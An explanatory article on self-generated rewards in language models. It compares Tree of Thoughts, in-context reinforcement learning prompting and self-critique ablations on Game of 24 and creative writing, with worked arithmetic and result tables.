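# Can a language model usefully score its own outputs? Self-generated rewards on Game of 24 and creative writing

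## What it means for a model to score its own work

A self-generated reward, or self-score, is a number that a language model assigns to its own output and that then guides the model's later attempts or its training. A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a prompt, which can contain a question, examples, instructions or earlier answers, and produces a response piece by piece. The response depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. The same weights can respond to any prompt, so one model can act as both generator and judge. It first writes an answer to a problem, then receives that answer with marking instructions and writes a grade.

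An ordinary program connects the two roles. It sends the problem to the model, copies the answer into the judge's prompt, reads the grade out of the reply and passes it to the next step. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) built such a loop with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in both roles. They ran it on an arithmetic puzzle, Game of 24, and on a constrained creative writing task. Both tasks come in this form from *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), and they make a useful pair because a program can check every answer to the puzzle but not the quality of a story.

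When a model scores its own work, the judge has the same weights as the generator, so it is unclear why a score that draws on no new knowledge should help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, calls feedback intrinsic when it comes from the model alone and extrinsic when it draws on outside knowledge, tools or metrics. The term "self-improvement" often covers both. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) apply it to any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if a teacher model or a separate verifier supplies the scores. A loop built on self-scores is a narrower case because it uses neither.

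### What the score can do

The simplest use of a score is to choose among finished answers. In Best-of-N, the model writes N answers to the same problem independently, the judge scores each one, and the program keeps the answer with the highest score. For a problem $x$, answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a score $r$, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} r(x, y_i).$$

The N answers do not influence one another, so the score can help only if a good answer is among them and the judge ranks it first.

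A score can also go back into the prompt. Song and colleagues call their version in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) prompting. After each attempt, the program stores the answer and its score, labeled "Reward". The next prompt contains the stored attempts, the task and a short instruction. The instruction can be to write a response completely different from all earlier ones (exploration) or one that can earn a higher reward (exploitation). The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the longer prompt. Self-Refine, an older method, also feeds the model's evaluation of its work into the next attempt, but as written criticism rather than a number.

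A model's scores of its own work have the widest effect when they are used to train it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method called Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model writes candidate answers, grades them, and then trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) derives rewards from judgements in natural language instead of known correct answers, and the evaluator can be the model being trained. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, uses "self-improvement" only for such changes to the model and "self-refinement" for changes to a response in context.

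The harm from a wrong score depends on how the score is used. In Best-of-N, it affects only one answer. In a prompt, it can mislead every later attempt at the same problem, and in training, it changes how the model responds to problems it has not yet seen.

### Game of 24

In Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and parentheses. For example, with 4, 9, 10 and 13, subtracting 4 from 10 leaves 6, 9 and 13. Subtracting 9 from 13 then leaves 4 and 6, whose product is 24. The full solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24, though 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) also works.

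Researchers took their Game of 24 test problems from the puzzle site 4 Numbers. According to its page *How many different situations are there?*, there are 1,820 different sets of four numbers between 1 and 13, and 1,362 of them have a solution. The site ranks the solvable sets by how long people take to solve them. The usual test uses sets 901 to 1,000, so every test problem is solvable and fairly hard for a person.

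Game of 24 requires two different judgements. The first is whether a finished expression uses each of the four numbers once and equals 24. This takes only arithmetic, which SymPy, a free library for symbolic mathematics, does without error. The second is whether an unfinished attempt can still reach 24 with the three numbers that remain after the player has combined two.

This second judgement requires search. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ yield at most six results: $a+b$, $a \times b$, $a-b$, $b-a$, $a/b$ and $b/a$. With three numbers, there are three pairs to combine first, six results for each pair, and six ways to finish, for a total of 108 routes. With four numbers, there are 3,888. A judge needs only one working route to support the verdict that 24 is still reachable, but must rule out every route to be certain that it is not.

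Alcock, Asif and colleagues (2020) proved in *Arithmetic Expression Construction* that the general version of the puzzle, with any quantity of numbers and any target, is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check by evaluating it, but no known method decides quickly in every case whether a solution exists. With only four numbers, this matters little in practice, because a short program can try all 3,888 ways to combine them in a moment. A language model that has to give its verdict in a few words does not carry out that search unless it writes it out.

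Song and colleagues use the harder judgement as their reward. Their generator writes three steps and a final expression. It is told not to try again, whether or not the result is correct, so scoring is left to the judge. The judge looks at each step and the numbers left after it, and gives 3 points if 24 is surely reachable, 1 if it is likely and 0 if it is impossible. A sample prompt in their paper includes an attempt at 4, 9, 10 and 13. The attempt begins with 9 + 10 = 19, leaving 4, 13 and 19, and the judge gives 3 points. The next step, 19 − 13 = 6, leaves 4 and 6, and the judge gives another 3. Both scores are right, because 4 × 6 is 24. But the generator then adds the two numbers to get 10, and the judge gives the last step 0. The scores therefore show the step at which a promising attempt failed.

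### The creative writing task

In the creative writing task, the model is given four unrelated sentences and must write a coherent passage of four short paragraphs, each ending with one of them. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* reproduces one input from the original set. The first sentence is about doing handstands, and the second is "It caught him off guard that space smelled of seared steak." The third is about a woman who switches to sign language when an unwelcome man tries to pick her up, and the fourth is about how everyone who knows you sees you differently.

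A program can verify part of this by counting the paragraphs and comparing the end of each with the required sentence, character by character. It can't verify coherence this way, because there is no correct passage to compare with, and two good passages may share nothing except the four given sentences. A program could count recurring names or linking words, but a muddled story can contain plenty of both. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) leaves creative writing out of its experiments because the task has no formal notion of correctness and critiques of the same text can vary widely. Judging coherence therefore depends on the opinion of human readers or a language model.

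Song and colleagues ask GPT-4.1 for that opinion as a whole number from 1 to 10. The judge's prompt contains a fixed paragraph about a quiet dawn, unrelated to the four sentences. A score of 5 means that the new passage is as coherent as this paragraph, and a score of 10 means that it is much more coherent. The judge gives one score to the finished passage and does not score the plan or individual paragraphs.

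### The self-score and the true measure

Song and colleagues write $r$ for the reward available to the method and $r^*$ for the standard they use to evaluate the results, which the method is not supposed to have access to. In Game of 24, $r$ consists of the judge's points for the steps, and $r^*$ is 1 if SymPy confirms the final expression and 0 if it does not. If the program used the SymPy result to decide when to stop or which answer to keep, the same check would become an outside verifier, meaning a check independent of the model's scores, and the loop would no longer run on self-scores alone.

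For creative writing, the two measures are more alike. The true measure is AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model picks the better of two responses, with a correction for length. A language model therefore produces both $r$, which rates coherence against a fixed paragraph, and $r^*$, which compares the outputs of two methods. This kind of $r^*$ is "true" only because the researchers have chosen it as their standard.

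Where answers are simply right or wrong, a judge can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose that it accepts an answer whenever the score reaches some threshold $\tau$. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it turns down:

$$\text{FAR} = P(r \ge \tau \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \text{FRR} = P(r < \tau \mid r^* = 1).$$

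Stechly and colleagues call the share of wrong answers a judge accepts its false positive rate, and the share of right answers it rejects its false negative rate. How much these errors matter depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. It then accepts 9 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so fewer than half of the 17 answers it accepts are correct, although both error rates look modest.

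The effect of each error also depends on the design of the loop. In the loop that Stechly and colleagues built with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, an accepted answer ends the run, so a false acceptance is final. After a false rejection, the model replaces an answer that was already correct. False acceptance and false rejection rates do not apply to the writing task, where no passage is simply right. For that task, the only available check is whether other readers or judges also prefer the passages with higher self-scores.

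### Three ways of reporting success

The same run can look like a success or a failure depending on what the researchers count. The average over attempts is the share of all attempts that are correct. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a measure of this kind in *Phantom Gains*, drawing 128 answers per problem and recording the proportion that are right. Success at the current attempt counts only the latest answer, so it can fall as well as rise. Best-so-far success counts a problem as solved once any attempt has been correct, whether or not the model can identify which one.

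Here are three attempts to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The first and third are wrong answers from the sample prompt of Song and colleagues, and the second is a correct solution included for illustration.

| Attempt | Expression | Value | Success at this attempt ($r^*$) | Average over attempts | Best-so-far success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (13 − (10 − 4)) × 9 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) | 24 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
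| 3 | ((9 + 10) − 13) + 4 | 10 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

After the third attempt, the current answer is wrong, the average success rate is one third, and the best-so-far figure is 1. None of these figures shows which answer a user would receive if the program kept the attempt with the highest self-score. In the sample prompt, the wrong answers have totals of 3 and 6 points. If the judge misread the correct attempt and gave it no points, the program would return the third expression, which equals 10, and the best-so-far figure would still be 1.

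Best-so-far success is easy to misread because it can never go down and it rises with the number of attempts even without a judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 5% and 50 attempts, this is about 92%, while the average over attempts stays at 5%. In the writing task, the three figures describe grades instead of solved problems, and rising self-scores are evidence about $r$ but not yet about $r^*$.

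### Three positions

Song and colleagues expect self-scoring to improve a model's answers without outside feedback, because they hypothesize that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. Stechly and colleagues attribute the gains from repeated guessing and checking mainly to the extra guesses combined with a sound outside check, and they consider the model's own judgments a poor substitute for that check. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) adopts a middle view from earlier theoretical work, in which self-scoring "sharpens" the model by making it more likely to give answers that it could already produce and already rates highly, without creating new knowledge.

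## The case for self-scoring: imperfect scores still help

The case for self-scoring starts from the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one, which Song and colleagues call a "widely believed hypothesis". A model scoring its own answers will still make mistakes, so the case also depends on how accurate the scores must be. *Tree of Thoughts* states that its model's scores "do not need to be perfect". They only had to help a program decide which unfinished attempts to continue.

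### Why judging can be easier

Game of 24 shows how judging an answer could be easier than writing one, though neither paper proves that it is. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to a first step, such as 10 + 4 = 14, before it has worked out where that step leads. In *Tree of Thoughts*, about 60% of GPT-4's step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first step. When the model judges a first step, that step is already in its prompt, and it can use its whole reply to look for a way to reach 24.

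Scoring a partial solution is also a smaller problem than choosing the first step. There are 3,888 possible routes at the start, 108 after one step, and only six after two. The same model can therefore judge a first step better than it could when choosing it. On this account, self-scoring adds computation at a useful point and needs no new knowledge.

The advantage shrinks when the remaining numbers can't make 24, because the model then has to rule out every combination. The prompts in *Tree of Thoughts* encourage a faster estimate for such cases. The model tries a few combinations and otherwise judges by size, dismissing 1, 2 and 3, for example, as too small.

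The parallel claim for creative writing is that noticing a break in coherence in a finished story is easier than planning four paragraphs that each end with a different, unrelated sentence. This is plausible, but nobody can count the ways to write a coherent story.

### How accurate a score has to be

A judge that is too inaccurate to have the final say can still be useful as a filter. The judge described earlier, which accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, raises the share of right answers from 10% to 47%. Most of the answers it accepts are still wrong, but a program that continues with them has a much better set to work from.

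Let $p$ be the share of right answers before judging. Among the accepted answers, the odds of being right are

$$\frac{P(r^* = 1 \mid r \ge \tau)}{P(r^* = 0 \mid r \ge \tau)} = \frac{1 - \text{FRR}}{\text{FAR}} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The judge affects only the first fraction, which is 0.8/0.1 = 8 in the example. If the score is unrelated to correctness, this fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Any value above 1 improves the odds, so a score can sometimes be wrong and still help.

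False rejections also do less harm when a problem has several good routes. The set 4, 9, 10 and 13 has at least four good openings: 10 − 4, 13 − 9, 13 − 10 and 9 + 10. If the judge had an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, it would reject all four only 0.16% of the time. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because one model with one prompt may misjudge all four for the same reason, and asking it again would not help.

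Game-playing programs have long used rough scores in this way. A chess program usually cannot calculate whether a position is winning, so it uses an estimate to decide which lines of play to examine further. Programmers wrote the rules for that estimate in the chess computer Deep Blue, while the Go program AlphaGo learned its own from games. *Tree of Thoughts* presents a language model's reasoning about a position as a third source of such estimates.

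### Tree of Thoughts on Game of 24

The experiments date from May 2023 and used GPT-4, then the state of the art. The method builds a solution one arithmetic step at a time. A program gives GPT-4 the four numbers and asks for possible next steps. The example in the prompt lists eight such steps for 2, 8, 8 and 14, each with the numbers it would leave. The program then asks GPT-4 three times whether each set of remaining numbers can reach 24. The possible labels are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible".

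The program keeps the five candidates with the highest scores, prompts the model for next steps from each, and repeats the process. If the model again lists eight steps for each, the second round produces 40 candidates to judge. The program never returns to a candidate it has dropped. This method is a breadth-first search that keeps only five candidates per round.

Yao (2023) published the code and prompts in *tree of thought llm*. The code converts "sure" to 20, the middle label (worded "likely" in the code) to 1, and "impossible" to 0.001, then adds up the three verdicts. One "sure" and two "impossible" verdicts total 20.002, while three "likely" verdicts total only 3. A comment in the code marks these weights as ad hoc. They favour false acceptance over false rejection, which suits a search that can carry a few bad candidates.

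After the three arithmetic steps, GPT-4 writes the full expression and then judges whether it uses each number exactly once and equals 24. The researchers use SymPy only to count successes, not to choose answers.

The scoring prompt teaches the labels through worked examples, which show how rough the labels are. One example labels 5, 6 and 6 "likely" after two failed combinations, even though 5 × 6 − 6 = 24. Another gives the same label to 5, 7 and 8, which cannot reach 24. Yao's instructions for the code include a sample solution for 4, 5, 6 and 10 that begins with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 5, 6 and 6. The "likely" label is enough to rank such a set above everything marked "impossible".

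*Tree of Thoughts* compares this search with simpler uses of GPT-4 on the 100 test puzzles:

| Method | What selects or corrects the answer | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, average of 100 samples | Nothing | 7.3% |
| Step-by-step answer, average of 100 samples | Nothing | 4.0% |
| Most common of 100 step-by-step answers | Majority vote | 9.0% |
| Direct answer with up to 10 revisions | Outside check signals errors | 27% |
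| Best of 100 direct answers | Outside check | 33% |
| Best of 100 step-by-step answers | Outside check | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate | GPT-4's labels | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates | GPT-4's labels | 74% |

The 49% figure is surprisingly low. If every step-by-step attempt had a 4% chance of success on every puzzle, 100 independent attempts would solve about 98% of the puzzles. The lower result means that GPT-4 solved some puzzles repeatedly and failed at about half of them 100 times in a row. On the puzzles it kept failing, more samples of the same kind would help little, and a method that changes where the model searches would help more.

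The tree search generated about 5,500 tokens (the pieces in which a model reads and writes text) per puzzle, compared with 6,700 for 100 step-by-step attempts, so its gain did not come from generating more text. The tree search did cost more, at $0.74 per puzzle compared with $0.47.

### What counted as a success

The paper does not explain how the five answers left at the end for each puzzle become the published 74%. Yao's main program checks every kept answer with SymPy and prints two figures: the average share of kept answers that are right, and the share of puzzles with at least one right answer among those kept. The code does not show which figure was published.

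On either reading, the final five included a right answer for at least 74% of the puzzles, because the average can never exceed the share of puzzles with at least one right answer. That is a strong result compared with 49%, where the outside check had 100 candidates to choose from. However, a user who took the top-ranked answer would not necessarily be right 74% of the time.

With one kept candidate, the two figures are identical, so the 45% is the paper's clearest evidence for self-scoring. The search chose the answer using only GPT-4's labels, and the starting point was 4%. The exact values still warrant some caution because the original run was done in a notebook, and the researchers got 69% when they repeated the five-candidate search with the published code. Yao attributes the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output.

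These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the labels. In the tree search, the model is also prompted to list different next steps, which it is not in step-by-step sampling, so some of the gain may come from that variety.

An experiment with small crosswords in *Tree of Thoughts* comes closer to testing the judgements themselves. GPT-4 filled in words one by one, and the program abandoned a partly filled grid whenever GPT-4 judged one of the remaining clues impossible. GPT-4 sometimes judged wrongly, mistaking "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a typing error and rejecting words in grids that were already correct. Yet the method solved 4 of 20 crosswords with this pruning and only 1 without it.

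The search reached the correct grid at some point for 7 crosswords with pruning and 4 without. The pruned search had failed to solve 3 of those 4 within its 100-step limit. False rejections therefore kept it from some solutions, but pruning helped more than it hurt overall. With only 20 crosswords, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The search also worked with a weaker judge on Game of 24, solving 64% of the puzzles when GPT-3.5 scored GPT-4's outputs.

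### In-context reinforcement learning prompting

Tree of Thoughts uses scores to decide which attempts to keep, but doesn't include them in the generator's input. Song and colleagues do include them. Their method is named after reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more, normally through changes to its weights. Earlier researchers had trained networks on many tasks and found that the networks could then improve at a new task with their weights fixed, as the record of their own attempts grew. Song and colleagues hypothesize that large language models already have this ability from their ordinary training.

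In each round, GPT-4.1 writes one complete attempt and then scores it using the judge's prompt. The program adds the attempt and its score to the store of earlier attempts, which Song and colleagues call the experience buffer.

Let $\mathcal{B}_{k-1}$ be the buffer after $k-1$ rounds, $s_{\text{task}}$ the task description and $s_{\text{ICRL}}$ the instruction. The model with weights $\theta$ then produces attempt $y_k$, and the buffer grows:

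$$y_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \mathcal{B}_{k-1}, s_{\text{task}}, s_{\text{ICRL}}), \qquad \mathcal{B}_k = \mathcal{B}_{k-1} \cup \{(y_k, r(y_k))\}.$$

On Game of 24, the loop ran for 50 rounds per puzzle. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 partly because it handles long prompts well.

The buffer keeps failures as well as successes because Song and colleagues want the model to learn from both. An earlier technique for improving prompts showed the model only the 20 best-scoring examples and filtered out errors. Song and colleagues also deliberately leave out other aids, such as written criticism or a rule for selecting past attempts. They argue that if answers improve without these aids, the most likely cause is the model's own ability to use rewards.

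The task description contains five worked solutions to other puzzles, mainly to set the format. In ICRL Preset, the program alternates between exploration instructions in even-numbered rounds and exploitation instructions in odd-numbered ones. In ICRL Autonomous, every prompt describes both options and the model picks one.

The model cannot literally follow the exploration instruction throughout a run, taking completely different steps each time, because four numbers allow at most 36 different first steps and a run has 50 attempts. In practice, the instruction encourages variety. Only exploitation depends on the scores, since a model can avoid repeating itself without knowing how well it did.

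The judge gives one of three verdicts, as in *Tree of Thoughts*, but their values of 3, 1 and 0 are closer together, so three "likely" verdicts count as much as one "sure". The judge's prompt is also less careful than the one in *Tree of Thoughts*. It has no worked examples, refers to two remaining numbers even after the first step, when three remain, and includes no separate question about whether the final expression is correct.

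### The sample buffer, checked by hand

A sample prompt in the paper contains three failed attempts at 4, 9, 10 and 13, with a score for each step. All nine scores are correct:

| Attempt and step | Numbers left | Score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first: 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 3 | 6 × (13 − 9) = 24 |
| 1, second: 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | 0 | Sum 16, product 63, difference 2; neither quotient is 24 |
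| 1, third: 9 × 7 = 63 | 63 | 0 | Not 24 |
| 2, first: 10 + 4 = 14 | 9, 13, 14 | 0 | No route works; the closest is 13 × 14 ÷ 9, about 20.2 |
| 2, second: 14 + 9 = 23 | 13, 23 | 0 | Sum 36, product 299, difference 10; neither quotient is 24 |
| 2, third: 23 + 13 = 36 | 36 | 0 | Not 24 |
| 3, first: 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 3 | 4 × (19 − 13) = 24 |
| 3, second: 19 − 13 = 6 | 4, 6 | 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
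| 3, third: 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 | Not 24 |

One line of arithmetic is enough to establish eight of these scores. The exception is the 0 for 9, 13 and 14, which is certain only after a search through every way of combining the three numbers. It is also the most useful of the zeros, because the generator can use it to avoid an opening that can never reach 24.

Each attempt also has a fourth number after its final expression. These numbers are 3, 0 and 6, and each equals the sum of its attempt's three step scores, so a correct attempt with correct scores would total 9.

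The scores contain enough information to repair the first attempt as well as the third. The first attempt's opening step scored 3 and its next step scored 0, so the model should keep the opening and continue with 13 − 9 instead of 13 − 6. The buffer doesn't state these repairs, so the generator has to infer them from where the scores drop. A single score for the whole attempt would not show where it went wrong.

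This example only illustrates the format, since nine scores from one puzzle are too few to show how accurate the judge is. The worked examples in the paper's sample task description also include a full solution for the same four numbers, so a failure followed by a success on this puzzle would not prove much.

### Results after 50 attempts

Song and colleagues tested the method on 100 puzzles. The table shows best-so-far success, the share of puzzles for which SymPy confirmed at least one attempt as correct. The two step-by-step methods had one attempt per puzzle, and the others had 50.

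| Method | Attempts | What the generator receives from earlier attempts | Best-so-far success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRL Preset | 50 | All attempts and scores | 90% |
| ICRL Autonomous | 50 | All attempts and scores | 84% |
| Best-of-N | 50 | Nothing | 49% |
| Self-Refine | 50 | Attempts and written feedback | 47% |
| Long step-by-step answer | 1 | Nothing | 47% |
| Reflexion | 50 | Written reflections based on scores | 44% |
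| Short step-by-step answer | 1 | Nothing | 6% |

In the short step-by-step condition, GPT-4.1 wrote three steps and an expression, just as it did in each ICRL round. The long condition's prompt told it to reason at length and keep retrying before giving its final answer. That change alone raised success from 6% to 47% in a single response. Much of GPT-4.1's difficulty with the short format evidently came from having too little room to try things out and check them.

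Best-of-N normally returns the answer with the highest self-score, but here the researchers used SymPy to pick out a correct answer. A puzzle therefore counts as solved if any of the 50 independent answers is right, the same rule used for ICRL's best-so-far success. Comparing ICRL's 90% with Best-of-N's 49% is fair in this respect, since both methods also had 50 attempts. As with GPT-4, independent attempts solved far fewer puzzles than their average success rate would suggest. If each attempt had a 6% chance of success on every puzzle, 50 attempts would solve about 95% of the puzzles.

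Self-Refine replaces the score with written feedback, while Reflexion adds a written reflection to the score. In Reflexion, the model reads the score, writes about what went wrong, and receives that reflection in its next prompt. Suppose an attempt at 4, 9, 10 and 13 ends with 6 + 4 = 10. Self-Refine's feedback might be that the last step should multiply. In Reflexion, a low score might lead to a general lesson, such as testing every operation on the last two numbers. Under ICRL prompting, the model would see only the attempt and the scores 3, 3 and 0.

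The two methods that use written feedback, Self-Refine (47%) and Reflexion (44%), did no better than fresh, independent attempts (49%), even though their histories could grow as long as the model allowed. ICRL prompting was therefore the only repeated method that gained from seeing its earlier attempts. With 100 puzzles, its lead of about 40 points is far too large to be chance, but the 6-point gap between Preset and Autonomous could easily be.

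The 90% is a best-so-far figure, which can't fall, so it could include a puzzle that the model solved in round 12 and got wrong in round 50. Song and colleagues also plotted success at the current attempt. Preset again came out highest, though its curve rose and fell as the rounds alternated between exploration and exploitation. Its higher success on this measure is some evidence that the attempts themselves improved.

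ICRL also takes more computation than Best-of-N for the same number of attempts. By round 50, its prompt contains 49 earlier attempts. Over all 50 rounds, the generator processes a total of 1,225 stored attempts per puzzle, while in Best-of-N it processes none. Scoring three steps per attempt adds another 150 verdicts from the judge. Song and colleagues did compare methods by money spent on ScienceWorld, a text-based set of simulated science experiments, and ICRL still came out ahead. But the rewards there came from the simulation rather than the model, so the result doesn't show whether self-scores are worth their cost.

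The comparison also doesn't show which part of the prompt improved performance. The prompt contains the generator's old attempts, their scores and an instruction to vary its approach, and any of these could help the generator avoid repeating a mistake. Song and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and found that performance dropped without the scores.

### Why numbers instead of criticism

A bare number can work better than an explanation. Song and colleagues argue that written self-criticism is only as good as the model's knowledge of the task. A model that misunderstands a problem can invent a fault, then follow its own false advice on the next attempt. If the criticism stays in the prompt, such errors accumulate. They cite Stechly and colleagues, who saw performance collapse over repeated rounds of self-correction.

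A numerical score rates an attempt without prescribing the next one. The generator therefore has to rely on patterns across many attempts, and the other scores may outweigh a single inaccurate one. Numerical scores also make the loop easy to extend, because the same prompt format works whether the reward comes from the model, a separate judge or a simulated environment. Reinforcement learning has a long record of success with only numerical rewards, including in chess and Go.

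The argument is more convincing for outside rewards than for self-scores. A self-score also depends on what the model knows, so a wrong score is as much an invention as wrong advice, though it avoids the extra damage of a detailed wrong instruction. Reflexion's 44% fits this explanation, because Reflexion started from the same scores as ICRL prompting and turned them into words. But the two methods also differ in their instructions and in what they store, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of using numbers instead of words. Song and colleagues conclude only that numerical feedback "might be a competing alternative" to verbal feedback.

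They are similarly cautious about self-scores, hypothesizing that a model's own evaluation has a lower ceiling than outside feedback. The scoring scheme suggests why. If GPT-4.1 gives 3 points to every step of a wrong attempt, the attempt gets the maximum score of 9, and the model has no reason to change it. If it gives 0 to a good opening, every later exploitation prompt steers the model away from a route that works. Both errors stay in the buffer for the rest of the run, whereas a reward from SymPy would at least expose the wrong answer immediately. None of the seven methods in the Game of 24 comparison gives the generator SymPy's result as a reward, so the results do not show how much lower that ceiling is.

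## The case against: more guesses and an outside check explain the gains

Sceptics dispute that judging an answer is easier for a language model than producing one. For many problems, including the general version of Game of 24, the best known programs do check answers more easily than they find them. Stechly and colleagues argue that this should make little difference to a language model if its answers come from "approximate retrieval", meaning that it produces text resembling its training data. Such a model writes the verdict that usually follows similar text instead of running a checking program, so it can be wrong however simple a proper check would be.

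Their planning tests used Blocksworld, in which the solver lists moves that rearrange blocks into a required pattern. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problem with unrelated names, so a move might read "succumb object a". A planning program handles both equally well because it uses only the rules. GPT-4 solved 40% of the ordinary problems and 4% of the disguised ones. People would also find the disguised version harder, but such a large gap suggests GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording.

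### The self-critique loop and its ablations

Stechly and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles as *Tree of Thoughts*. Their prompt asks for the answer first, so GPT-4 writes an expression without working through any steps beforehand. A second prompt asks GPT-4 whether the expression is correct. If GPT-4 accepts the expression, the run ends. Otherwise, the program puts all earlier answers and criticisms into a new prompt, and GPT-4 tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

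The researchers then ran ablations, replacing or removing parts of the loop. They first replaced the judge with an outside program, which was SymPy for Game of 24. One version of the program reported the first error it found, such as an expression that equals 15 instead of 24, and another reported only that the answer was wrong. Repeated sampling also removed the feedback and history, so GPT-4 received the original prompt each time until the program accepted an answer. Majority voting removed the program and returned the most common of 15 answers.

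| Version | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks and criticizes | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Outside check, reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Outside check, reports first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Outside check, 15 samples, no feedback | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Outside check, 25 samples, no feedback | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
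| Majority vote of 15 samples | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

On Game of 24, the drop from 5% to 3% is only two puzzles and could be chance. More importantly, up to 14 extra attempts brought no gain with GPT-4 as the judge, while the same loop with SymPy as the judge reached 38%. Repeated sampling alone accounts for 23 of those 33 extra points. Because it uses much shorter prompts, the researchers could also draw more samples, and with 25 samples it solved more puzzles than either feedback version.

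Extra guesses are of little use without a way to recognize the right one, as majority voting shows. But majority voting is a weak method for this puzzle, because one solution can be written in many ways and correct answers may split the vote. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from "having enough guesses and a sound verifier", meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer.

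Feedback may still have helped. With 15 attempts each, the two feedback versions solved 8 and 10 more puzzles than repeated sampling did. On 100 puzzles, differences of that size could be due to chance or to a real benefit.

The loop stops when the judge accepts an answer, so a single false acceptance ends the run with a wrong answer. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and the generator writes 15 wrong answers in a row, there is a 79% chance that the judge accepts at least one of them. False rejections also hurt results, and in a separate test GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of correct expressions.

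GPT-4's written criticism could also mislead. In one example, for the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11, GPT-4 rejects an expression and offers (11 − 2) × 5 + 8 as the correct solution, but that equals 53.

Accurate feedback did not always help either. In a sample run with 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 proposed 6 / (1/4), which equals 24 but leaves out a 1. The program's feedback listed the numbers the expression used and the numbers it should use. Multiplying by the missing 1 would have completed the solution, but GPT-4 instead tried (6 − 1) × (4 − 1), which equals 15. One round earlier, it had written a full, correct solution, but the program rejected the reply as malformed because it began with a comment.

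### Where self-criticism helped

In graph colouring, the solver gives each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. As a judge of these solutions, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its criticisms often cited connections that did not exist. The loop therefore throws away nearly every success, which explains the fall from 16% to 2%.

Blocksworld is the exception. Self-critique raised the score there from 40% to 55%, and GPT-4 rejected only about 15% of correct plans. The content of the feedback also mattered, as naming the first mistaken move raised the score from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 samples without feedback. Stechly and colleagues describe the differences between levels of feedback as very small, which does not fit this result. Accurate criticism can help more than extra guesses, at least for plans that a model can repair one move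 at a time.

An appendix weakens the case against self-checking on Game of 24. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step before giving its verdict, the self-critique loop's accuracy rose from 3% to 32%. That is close to the 38% reached when SymPy did the checking instead, and slightly above the 28% from drawing 15 samples and checking them with SymPy. Step-by-step checking produced 17 times as much text, which more than doubled the cost of checking.

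The cause of the improvement is not entirely clear, because both sample prompts ask whether an expression uses only the given numbers, but only the longer one lists those numbers. Either way, the 3% comes from a judge with no room to reason before answering, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could judge with care. With step-by-step checking on the other tasks, graph colouring fell to 0%, Blocksworld slipped to 53%, and Mystery Blocksworld reached only 5%.

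The same appendix compares repeated sampling with the tree search that solved 74% of puzzles in *Tree of Thoughts*. Stechly and colleagues estimated that the search cost about as much as 150 step-by-step answers. They drew 150 direct answers per puzzle, used SymPy to find the correct ones, and solved 70%. They attribute most of the remaining difference to the search algorithm, which uses GPT-4 only to generate single steps and rough evaluations.

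The two figures are close, but SymPy searched through 150 answers in one case, while GPT-4's own labels narrowed the candidates to five in the other. Even if SymPy then had to find the right one among those five, the labels had already done much of the selection. The comparison therefore supports the claim that many guesses and an outside check can match a more elaborate method, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were useless.

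### Fair comparisons

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion on questions that were easier for models. A model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, with no outside information. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, two rounds of review lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4 and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2, an open model.

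Huang and colleagues found that earlier researchers who reported gains on the same kinds of questions had used the known correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. This rule keeps the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the rule but fell to 74.7% without it. On multiple-choice questions, even a model that switched to another option at random would score higher under the rule.

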